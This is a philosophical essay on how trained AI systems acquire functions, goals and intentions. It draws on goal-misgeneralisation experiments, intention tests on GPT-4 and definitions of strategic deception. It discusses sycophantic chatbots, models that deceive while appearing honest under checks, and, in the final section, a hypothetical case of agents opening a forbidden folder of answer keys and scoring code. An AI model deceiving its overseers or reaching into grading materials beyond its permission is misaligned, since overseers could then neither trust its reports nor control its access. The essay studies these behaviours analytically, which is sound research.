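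Cappelen and Dever suggest that purposes may help determine what an AI system's states mean, but they leave open where those purposes come from. They list as possible sources the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the joint goals of the people and the machine. They would choose whichever source lets people learn the most from interpreting the system.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection, because weights that reduce errors are more likely to last, and that a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing errors. Gradient descent changes weights in a direction that reduces errors, whereas mutations are random. They don't think this difference matters, because evolution and training both establish a goal and a contrast between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

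They also describe a network that seems to have parts with such functions. Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A separate program could work out from the network's internal states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered these states, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. A natural explanation is that training strengthened these states because keeping track of the board helped the network predict legal moves. If so, keeping track of the board is their training function.

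Dretske's emphasis on learning may suit networks better than it suits animals. He thought that an artefact couldn't have meanings of its own when it was built, but could acquire them by learning. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning and later use, and that animals have no such line. Many networks do have something like it, because engineers stop adjusting the weights before they release the system.

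### A horse detector and a cow at night

Suppose that part of an image-recognition network becomes active when a picture shows a horse, but also when it shows a cow in a dark field. Researchers might say that this part detects horses and has made a mistake about the cow, or that it detects "horses or cows at night" and has made no mistake. Correlations alone can't settle which description is right, because of the disjunction problem.

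Training history might show what a part of a network is for. If a part responds to both horses and a cow, but became stronger because its response to horses helped the network label them correctly, then its training function is to detect horses, and its response to the cow is an error. A part that responds to an odd mixture of things may therefore have one simple function that it performs imperfectly, and researchers who only record what activates it would miss this.

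History also explains why the detector is about horses and not the other way around. Each carries as much information about the other, but training adjusted the detector to fit the horses, and nothing adjusted the horses to fit it.

If no dark cows appeared in training, training neither encouraged nor discouraged the part's response to them. The part grew stronger because it responded to horses, and its response to dark cows, like the redness of the fur-lined coat, adds nothing to that explanation. If the people who labelled the pictures had mistaken some dark cows for horses, responding to those cows would also have reduced the error, and the part's training function might then be to detect whatever the labellers called a horse.

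More worryingly, the network may contain no horse detector. Training scores the output of the whole network, so no single part has to detect one kind of thing. One part might respond to horses, dark cows, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, while other parts distinguish between them. The first part's response to the cow would then be part of a system that works. Training history may still give this part a function, but perhaps not one we could describe without also describing the other parts. Researchers therefore have to check whether a network has a horse detector, rather than assume it does because it recognises horses.

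Another approach is to ignore the network's history and look at what it predicts. If it predicts that turning on a light will reveal a horse, it is mistaken about the cow. If it gives a brown coat and black and white patches equal probability, it may not be mistaken. This test would be useful for a network that makes such predictions, but we would still need to know what makes one of its states a prediction of a *horse*, so the original problem also arises for predictions.

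### One network and no offspring

Networks don't reproduce, and training usually adjusts a single set of weights. In the example with one weight, the computer calculated which way to move *w* and moved it. It did not choose between 2.3 and 2.4 as rival values. If functions require selection among rivals, it is unclear what the rivals in training would be.

Accounts based on differential retention, such as Garson's generalised theory, partly answer this objection, because parts of a single network can outlast rival parts without reproducing. Goldstein and Levinstein report an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. At first the network memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had developed a general method that treated numbers as positions on a circle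 and also worked on new problems. The memorising parts then disappeared.

The network had two mechanisms for the same task, and one outlasted the other, as happens with connections in the kitten's visual cortex. On a retention account, the surviving mechanism's function is to add numbers.

But this doesn't work for every part of a network. Training may sometimes strengthen a part without weakening any rival. Garson's theory wouldn't obviously give that part a function, and loosening the theory until it did would make it harder to exclude the eroding rocks.

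A better reply for such cases is that gradient descent responds to effects. If a half-formed part already reduces the error a little, training strengthens it because of that effect, so the stronger part exists because of what the weaker one did. A ball rolling into a valley also follows a slope, but being lower has no effect that explains why the ball reaches the bottom. The trained part has the kind of history that made it reasonable to say what hearts are for, whether or not we call the process selection. The lack of offspring therefore doesn't show that trained parts have no functions, but a theory designed for animals needs some changes before it applies to trained parts.

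Engineers select in a more literal sense when they train several versions of a system and release the one that does best. But they choose between whole networks, based on whatever results they happened to measure, so we can infer little from their choice about the function of any one part.

### Present use instead of past training

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that AI systems, like screwdrivers, get their functions from people's purposes. ("Etiological" functions depend on causal history, and metasemantics studies why states mean what they do.) On this proposal, a system has a deployment function if people design, release or use it to do something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if engineers trained it only to predict words.

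Engineers often don't know what the parts of a network do, so it is harder to see how people's purposes could give those parts functions. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts therefore can't get functions from engineers' intentions. The proposal's answer is an analogy with ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped by forming plates, so forming plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, a part of a network has the function of doing whatever it does to help the system do its job.

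The deployment-function account resembles Cummins's causal-role account, but it adds a standard, which is the job people mean the system to do. A part that stops contributing to that job has malfunctioned. If a part contributes by carrying information about capital cities, it misrepresents when it gets a capital wrong. Training functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. On this proposal, deployment functions are still more relevant to research, because researchers mostly want to predict failures and improve performance in the jobs people now use systems for.

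An older example of Dennett's shows how a change of use can change what counts as an error. An American vending machine has a detector that enters a certain state when it accepts a quarter. A metal slug sometimes triggers the same state, which is a mistake only because the machine's makers and owners want it to detect quarters. The detector also can't distinguish quarters from some Panamanian quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock. If someone moves the machine to Panama to take quarter-balboas, those become the right coins and an American quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

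Dennett thinks the detector's function changes when someone selects it for a new use. If a Panamanian drinks seller chose the machine because it could detect balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If the machine was shipped there by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, though it could soon gain the new function once people noticed it was useful.

Similarly, a farmer could use the horse detector to count grazing animals after dark. Its response to a cow would then be useful, so it would no longer be an error on the deployment account, though it would still be one on the training account.

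A vending machine is in only one country at a time, but a chatbot can serve an encyclopedia publisher and a language school at once. The same internal state might then be false in one use and have no particular content in the other. A defender could accept this and say that content is always relative to a use. That seems fine for judging whether the chatbot is doing its job, but it is less helpful for explaining why the chatbot gave a certain answer, because the same weights process the same words in the same way for both customers.

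Parts that do something nobody wants are a bigger problem for the account. Suppose the publisher's chatbot has a part that detects the user's opinion and makes the answer agree with it. This part doesn't help to give accurate answers, so it has no deployment function in this use, and the account doesn't explain what it represents. But a researcher trying to predict the chatbot's failures would want to find it. Its training function describes it better. The part detects opinions because doing so won approval in training, and it may do this very well. Training functions are therefore better for explaining how an unwanted part works, although deployment functions help to explain how a useful part goes wrong.

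### What would make a goal the system's own?

Someone could know how engineers trained a chatbot and what its customers use it for, and still not know whether it pursues anything. Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that to be an agent, a system needs some coherence among its goals, as well as the ability to represent them and work out how to reach them. For example, someone at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep the respect of his friends. If he weighs these goals differently from one minute to the next, each action may undo what the last one achieved.

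Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, and accepts that people are often incoherent. He thinks the need for it grows as a system's ways of choosing actions become more complex, and that engineers could build it in or train it. On views like Dennett's, some coherence comes automatically, since only fairly consistent behaviour justifies attributing goals, whereas a theory based on inner representations has to add coherence as a separate requirement.

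A chatbot might tell one user that Canberra is the capital of Australia and agree with the next that it is Sydney. This behaviour is incoherent as a pursuit of accuracy but coherent as an attempt to please whoever is asking. So before calling a system incoherent, one should check whether its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of some other goal. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. In 2024, they found the evidence suggestive, particularly from games, but inconclusive.

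A critic of Shea could say that coherence is too easy to achieve. A homing missile consistently pursues one end, but that doesn't make the target its own choice. Shea can reply that coherence is only one dimension of agency. Another is the sophistication of a system's ways of choosing what to do, and the missile's are crude. He also doesn't claim that coherence determines whose goal it is.

Others think no artefact can have ends of its own. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) bases this view on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and made ones. An acorn has within it the source of its growth into an oak. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but it is for sleeping on only because people made it for that. On Fourie's account, the ends of AI systems likewise come from outside, through design, training and deployment, and can conflict. An imposed end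 can also lead to behaviour that nobody asked for. Just as someone who wants a house needs bricks, a system trained to plan far ahead may need to acquire resources when they are scarce.

The best reply is that where an end came from doesn't settle whose end it is now. Breeders and trainers made the sheepdog eager to herd, but the dog still wants to herd the sheep. Similarly, Dennett imagines someone who wants to hibernate until 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect her while she sleeps. The robot has to find energy, make plans and form alliances with other robots, one of which might even persuade it to abandon its mission. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are still only hers, then our goals belong to our genes, because natural selection built us to preserve them. Fourie could answer that people and dogs are living things with natures of their own, which breeding and training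 only redirect. Fourie would then need to explain why being alive makes the difference.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that algorithms act on behalf of real agents and can only imitate agency. Living things make and maintain themselves. A cell, for example, produces its own proteins and membranes and controls what passes in and out. Its most basic goal is to keep itself going, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm depends on people for its instructions, data and computer, and works towards targets that they chose.

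But Jaeger's kind of agency doesn't require thought, and even a bacterium swimming towards food has it. So an algorithm might lack this agency and still have what matters more for intention, a state that represents an end and guides its choice of means. Jaeger also argues that language models can't set their own goals because people program them for a task, such as completing text. That task is what training rewarded, but the trained system doesn't necessarily pursue it, just as fish don't pursue descendants even though natural selection favoured those that left more of them.

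Jaeger does identify a real difference between the fish and the chatbot. A fish starves if it never catches anything, but a chatbot that annoys every user comes to no harm unless someone retrains it or switches it off. Still, if the chatbot's own states represent pleasing the user as an end and lead it to find ways of doing so, the goal is in a good sense its own, even if success doesn't matter to it the way food matters to a fish.

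## How to find out what a trained system is pursuing

Engineers can train agents that behave much like the fish and run tests on them that nobody could run on a fish. They can look up every reward an agent received, repeat its training with one detail changed, and read every number in its network. Many of the agents that researchers have studied this way play simple games and learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens whatever led to a reward.

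### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on randomly generated levels. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

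This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system placed in new conditions competently pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. The makers had chosen the right reward, since they never rewarded the agent for reaching the wall. But the coin was always at the end of the training levels, so an agent that pursued the coin would have earned no more reward than one that pursued the end of the level. The training levels were like Fodor's imaginary ponds, where all the small, dark, moving things were flies, except that the researchers could later move the coin away from the end of the level and watch what the agent did.

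The agent probably wasn't even pursuing the end of the level. Its network had two parts: an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and so helped train the actor. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then built an end wall that the agent could walk through. An actor pursuing what the critic rated most highly should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The actor reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

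So the actor and critic in the same network implied different goals for the agent, and only the goal implied by the actor predicted what the agent did at the new wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could go wrong even if its critic had learned to assign value to the right thing, so engineers who checked only the critic might miss the fault.

"Move right" may be too simple to call a goal. The agent jumped in one place and dodged in another, so its behaviour was goal-directed in the weak sense that a homing missile's is. But a rule such as "go right, and jump when something is in the way" might explain this behaviour just as well, and these tests don't show that the agent would ever go left to get further right.

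A maze tests this better, because the route to a place may first lead away from it. In the first of two maze experiments, an agent shown as a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Every maze had a different layout, so no fixed series of turns would have got it there, and "goal" seems a fair word for the corner. Other agents trained with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, and they still used location as a guide unless that region was quite large.

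Another agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and it needed a key for each chest. Its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was already carrying. The agent got to real keys by many routes, which suggests that it had a goal, and "it wants keys" describes that goal. But the description leaves out the agent's poor key detector, which a picture of a key could set off, much as tinsel makes the fish bite.

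Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to decide whether a system has a goal at all. They compare two explanations of the path it took. On one, it was an agent heading for some goal. On the other, it was a "device", which simply follows some rule about what to do in each position. The first explanation gives the path this probability:

*p*(path, if an agent) = Σ *p*(path, given the goal) × *p*(goal)

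For each possible goal, one multiplies the probability that an agent with that goal would take the path by how plausible the goal was beforehand, then adds up the results. One does the same for each possible device. If the path is more probable on the agent explanation than on the device explanation, and the system still earns little reward, its behaviour is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

They tried this on a small grid, where the possible goals were the squares. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For a path from a system that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was only 0.07. These results are reassuring, but the researchers knew the right answers in advance, and they accept that the calculation soon becomes impossible for large systems because nobody can list all the goals. The calculation would help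 little with a single lunge by the fish, which is about equally likely whether the fish wants food, wants to bite or just responds to glints. It would help more if the fish swam around a pane of glass.

The failure in CoinRun was easy to prevent. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents went for the coin far more often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, describes an agent called ACE that first trained with the coin at the right-hand end. It then kept learning, without any information about rewards, in levels where the coin was elsewhere, and it learned to go for the coin. The standard agent had never met such levels. Both remedies depend on someone suspecting that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level.

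### A guide that goes the wrong way

The fish keeps biting although it gets no food, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that keeps up its behaviour even while losing reward. The agent moved around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and coloured spheres, and had to visit the spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, then left at an unpredictable moment. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

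The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following this partner despite the penalties and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its past rewards were among its inputs, so it had the information it needed to stop.

The agent steered around obstacles and followed its partner wherever it went, so it kept reaching the same outcome by different means, and "detector" doesn't describe all of that behavior. By contrast, when the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which nobody would describe as pursuing a new goal. But the agent's following also resembled the chicks' pursuit of a food cup that moved away from them, in that bad results didn't change it. The agent may still have been able to learn from penalties. Its partner had always been right in training, so it had never needed to learn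 that a run of penalties meant the partner was wrong.

Shah and colleagues use a deliberately weak definition of "goal". A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires to achieve it. By this definition, the fish has the goal of biting shiny things, even if the bare-response description is right. The definition is useful for spotting failures, but several goals can fit the same behaviour, and we can't use the definition to determine which of them, if any, the system represents.

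Another example shows how loosely the word "goal" can apply. In one game, agents were rewarded for collecting apples and penalized when a monster caught them, and they could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained only on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It still collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so its goal was somewhere between the intended one and always preferring shields. An agent trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

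The other example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers showed it ten worked examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then did a sum. When they asked Gopher for 6 plus 2, it asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralised goal as asking at least one question before answering. Saying that Gopher continued a pattern would be simpler, unless someone showed that it would find another way to ask a question when the usual way was blocked.

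They found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun, and they report a suggestion to train the agent that had the bad guide with a wider range of partners. They also admit that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in practice.

### Why the agents went for the yellow gem

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It is natural to say that the agent cared more about colour than shape.

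Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked into this by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them on over 10 million games. They first noticed that the original program shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent might therefore have gone for the gem just because it was visible more often. So they drew new objects and put them in a five-by-five maze with no dead ends. The first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

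They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, a number that set each network's starting weights and which mazes it trained on. Each agent played the same 1,000 test mazes. A trained agent typically needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at random, so a strange preference in a quick agent didn't mean it was generally confused. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object first about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

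Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line. Agents that wanted yellow things would have had no reason to choose it. The explanation is that a computer stores each picture in red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together with no blue. An agent could find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone, and training gave it no reason to prefer one over the other. An agent that relied on green could see both the gem and a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that red lines attracted fewer agents in the first test because the background patterns were uneven across the channels. When they retrained agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green one, the agents split about equally.

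The fault in this experiment is clearly better described as one in the agent's "detector". All the capable agents were good at reaching their target, but they differed in the feature they used to identify it. An engineer who thought the agent valued colour might have tried to teach it to value shape, when the problem was that it was reading only one channel of the picture. The engineer could fix that by training it on lines of several colours.

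This explanation is incomplete, though. Agents that strongly preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, but this accounted for only 56% of the variation among them. One agent preferred the green line, then the red line, then the gem, so it may have learned something about shape. Of another 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was both highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Its training differed from the others' only in the random seed. So knowing exactly how engineers trained a system isn't enough to tell what a particular copy is pursuing, and a claim about one copy may not hold for another.

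### A formula for intention

These experiments tell us what the agents went for, but an intention also requires that the agent did it for the sake of the outcome. The test that Ward and colleagues offer, in which one secures the outcome and asks whether another action would then be just as good, has an exact form. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, and let π′ be another policy it could have followed. *U* is how well things go by the agent's own lights. *Y* is a set of outcomes, and *W* the circumstances in which the agent brings them about. The agent intends *Y* if, for some π′,

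E[*U* with π] ≤ E[*U* with π′, when *Y* in *W* is fixed as π would have made it]

E is the expected value, or average over what might happen. In addition, no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances may satisfy the inequality. This condition excludes side effects. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. She intends all three together. The charity also sends her a newsletter, but the inequality holds without it, so she didn't intend to get the newsletter.

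In the earlier invented figures, a catch is worth 10 units, and each strike has a one-in-ten chance of a catch and takes 0.5 units of effort. A fish that cares only about food therefore gains 0.5 on average from striking. Suppose that whenever a strike would have caught a minnow, the minnow drifts into the fish's mouth anyway. Staying still is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the fish would stop striking, which means it intends to eat. A second fish cares only about biting, and a bite is worth 1 unit to it. Striking is also worth 0.5 to this fish, but free minnows are worth nothing to it, so it would keep striking, which means it doesn't intend to eat.

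| What the fish cares about | Striking | Staying still, with the meals secured | Staying still, with the bites secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Biting | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows what happens if the object enters the fish's mouth without a strike, just as it would have after one. Both fish would then stay still, so both intend to bite, though the first does so only as a means to a meal. We can therefore distinguish the two fish by securing the meals, but not by securing the bites. The bare-response description can't go into the table because, on that description, nothing is good or bad from the fish's own point of view.

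The formula applies to the situation as the agent takes it to be. Ward and colleagues discuss the case of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car through nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, since he didn't know who it was. Similarly, a fish that takes tinsel for a minnow can intend to eat, even though it gets no meal. But we can't fill in the formula's numbers unless we already know what the fish takes its situation to be and what it cares about.

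For that reason, Ward and colleagues add a version that uses only behaviour. The experimenter guarantees the outcome, and if the agent then changes what it does, it intended that outcome. When they placed a coin right in front of the standard CoinRun agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places took the coin instead, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Putting a coin within reach isn't quite the same as guaranteeing that the agent gets it, but the two agents clearly behaved differently.

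The behavioural version of the test covers a very broad range of systems, as Ward and colleagues accept. If someone heats a room with a fire, the thermostat leaves the boiler off, so by this test it intended the room to be warm. A fish that responds more weakly when its stomach is full would also pass. Psychologists deal with the problem of the full stomach by using outcome devaluation, in which they spoil one reward and leave the others alone. An equivalent for trained agents would guarantee one outcome and leave everything else in the game unchanged.

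### Did GPT-4 intend it?

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4, then one of the leading language models. They told it that the user thought he was having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 urged him to call emergency help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin if he wasn't allergic. Its answer changed once help was assured, so by their test, it had intended to get him help.

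They also instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on if he mentioned an apple. In another version, it learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It worked towards "monkey" first and then "banana", as an agent using a means to an end should.

Another result shows how easily the test can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Because GPT-4 behaved differently when the user already had the knowledge, the test implies that it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user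 named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

An experimenter secures an outcome for a language model by adding words to the prompt, and those words can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the outcome. One check would be to add different sentences that name the explosive without saying what the user knows. If GPT-4 refused those requests too, the name would explain the refusal. The tests also used only a few prompts, so they don't show how consistently GPT-4 would behave this way.

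### The case against measuring goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reviews several attempts to measure the degree to which a system is goal-directed. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that always takes the best route to some cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues separated willingness from ability in language models. They measured a model's abilities in controlled conditions, then worked out the best it could achieve with those abilities, so that they could see how fully it used them. This is an important improvement, since a weak system may try hard and still fail.

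Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective. Their argument relies on roughly these premises.

1. A measure of goal-directedness needs a precise statement of the goal and a model of the agent and its surroundings.
2. Nothing about the system settles how finely to state the goal.
3. Different reasonable models of the same situation give different results.
4. Looking inside the system doesn't help, because the same goal can take many different forms inside, and a goal may depend partly on the world outside.
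5. Therefore, a measurement reports how well a model fits a system, and not how goal-directed the system is in itself.

For the second premise, they ask what a mouse wants when it runs to some cheese. It may want this piece, any piece, something with protein in it, or not to be hungry. Similarly, the fish's goal could be described as "food", "prey" or "small fish". For the third, they imagine two mice that smell the same cheese. If one moves away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects of the second. Standard measures leave out the effect of other agents' decisions, and more realistic models soon require too much calculation.

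The second premise is true, but it supports less than it seems to. Speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, but once we have chosen one, the speed is objective. Likewise, anyone can check whether an agent prefers a yellow gem to a red line, even if "what the agent really wants" has no final answer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek moved from "yellow" to "whatever shows up in this channel" because only the second description predicted the choice of a green line. We can keep refining such a description as long as the refinements change our predictions of what the system does. The two mice show that a goal can be hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves point out that failing to measure something is no evidence that it is absent.

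They support the fourth premise with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But one could presumably identify a network's task by giving it examples of both and seeing which it sorted correctly. If so, the information was in the weights, and the program was a poor way to extract it. The experiment is a good warning against expecting every network to store the same goal in the same place, but it doesn't show that we couldn't learn what a network is pursuing by looking inside it.

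To show that a goal may depend on the outside world, they imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. This case seems to combine what the learning was for, which may be finding cheese, with what the mouse itself represents and pursues, which is something yellow. We can keep these apart, and we would need to know what the mouse pursues to predict what it would do in a room with a yellow sponge.

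Rajcic and Søgaard think measurement can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, but note that a simulation may soon be out of date because people keep changing how they use AI systems.

### When a false answer is a deception

The chatbot gave a false answer when it agreed that Sydney was the capital of Australia. Whether it deceived the learner depends on why it agreed. An answer can be deceptive under a functional definition without any intention behind it, but people who worry about deceptive AI usually mean something more deliberate.

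In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a paper still in progress, Thormann (2026) tries to say what it is for a system to pursue something, without assuming that AI systems have minds like ours. Thormann replaces beliefs and desires with simpler states that play some of the same roles. A belief-like state and a desire-like state must together have the function of causing behaviour that brings about what the desire-like state represents if what the belief-like state represents is true. This function comes from design, training or some other kind of selection. It must also be possible to change the behaviour by changing either state alone.

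By this standard, a table has neither kind of state, because it can't do anything different. A thermostat has both, since one can vary the temperature it registers and the temperature it is set to reach. Thormann accepts this result. An inborn strike signal that always triggers the same lunge has neither, because what it describes can't vary separately from what it commands. The outcome-guided fish, which combines the chance of a catch with the current value of a meal, would probably have both.

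A system then deceives someone strategically if it meets three conditions:

1. Its behaviour gives her a false belief, or keeps her from a true one.
2. It has a belief-like state that represents the truth.
3. It behaves this way because of a desire-like state that represents her having the false belief, or lacking the true one, and a belief-like state that represents this behaviour as a way to bring that about.

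The second condition separates deception from error. Thormann imagines a model that has picked up from internet forums the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. It tells a user so and supports the claim with a link. The user ends up with a false belief, but the model said what it believed. The third condition excludes reflexes, including trained ones. An opossum that plays dead whenever a predator appears misleads the predator without representing what the predator will think. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes a similar distinction between trying to make someone believe something and giving a response that training has instilled.

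There are at least three possible explanations for the chatbot's agreement. It may have had the wrong capital stored. It may have had the right one stored but agreed by reflex, because agreement won approval in training. Or it may have agreed because it represented agreement as a way to keep the learner from finding out her mistake. A purely behavioural definition of deception, such as Christian Tarsney's, treats all three alike. His definition counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs away from those she would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney defines deception this way because he thinks a system that can talk people into harmful choices is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

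That is a good reason for protecting the learner from all three. But engineers need to know which one they have before they can decide what to retrain. They could fix the first chatbot by training it on correct facts. To fix the second, they would have to stop rewarding agreement. If they penalised the third only when they caught it, they might teach it to mislead people in ways they didn't catch. The three would also behave differently in other conversations. If a user believed that the capital was Melbourne, the first would tell her it was Sydney, and the second would agree with her. The third might do either, depending on what it thought she already knew.

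Because of this last kind of flexibility, behaviour may not be enough to detect strategic deception. A system that adjusts its answers to what people can check could look honest whenever they check. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of deception inside language models. They typically train a probe, a small program that detects some property from the network's activity as it processes a sentence.

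Thormann reviews several results of this kind. Yang and colleagues (2024) told models either to answer honestly or to lie about statements that were true or false. Each of the four combinations produced a distinct pattern of activity. In models that could lie, the patterns for true and false statements changed places in the last layers when the model was lying. When the researchers replaced the lying pattern with the honest one, the model answered honestly, so the pattern was helping to cause the lie. Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models stories in which a character comes to believe something. A probe could decode both the character's belief and whether that belief was true from the model's activity.

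These results answer part of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument, because researchers found states they could read and changed the model's behavior by altering them. They don't yet show strategic deception. Yang's models lied because someone had told them to, so the state that caused the lie might represent "follow this instruction" rather than "make this person believe something false". Thormann thinks we still need evidence on whether a model represents the effect of its *own* answer on the listener. Researchers could train a probe to detect the model's representation of someone acquiring a false belief, check whether that representation is active just as the model gives a deceptive answer, and then disrupt it. If the model could no longer deceive, the representation probably helped cause the deception.

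Testing a deception detector requires examples of real deception and of honest error, and to collect them, researchers must already be able to tell the two apart. They can get clear examples by telling a model to lie, but a detector that recognises lies told on instruction may miss those that a model tells for its own ends. A detector that looks only for statements the model represents as false will also miss a model that misleads people with true ones. Deception also may not correspond to a single state inside the model. A chess program can act on the fact that one move is better than another without storing that fact in any one place, because the comparison is spread across its whole search. Deception might be spread across a network in the same way.

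### Agents that leave a written record

Some agents write down their reasoning as they work, which gives researchers another kind of evidence. Suppose a company tests several agents on programming problems, and the agents open a folder they had no permission to use. The folder holds the answer keys and the program that scores their work. The agents' notes are mostly about how the scorer works, so an investigator infers that they wanted to understand it rather than copy the answers.

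This evidence is much richer than a film of a fish, because the agents left a written record. But an agent's written reasoning is also output, and it may leave out or misdescribe what led to the action. Different agents may also have had different motives. The two aims, learning how the scorer works and getting the answers, could both serve the further aim of getting a high score.

The investigator could adapt Ward and colleagues' test to check her inference. She could set the problems again, giving some agents a full explanation of the scorer, others the answer keys, and a third group neither. If she is right, the explanation should do more than the answer keys to keep agents out of the folder. If either is enough to keep them out, a high score is the more likely goal. If neither makes a difference, the agents may be after something else, or may be repeating a way of working that training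 rewarded. The result would affect what engineers should change, because locking away the answer keys would do little to stop agents that wanted to understand the scorer.
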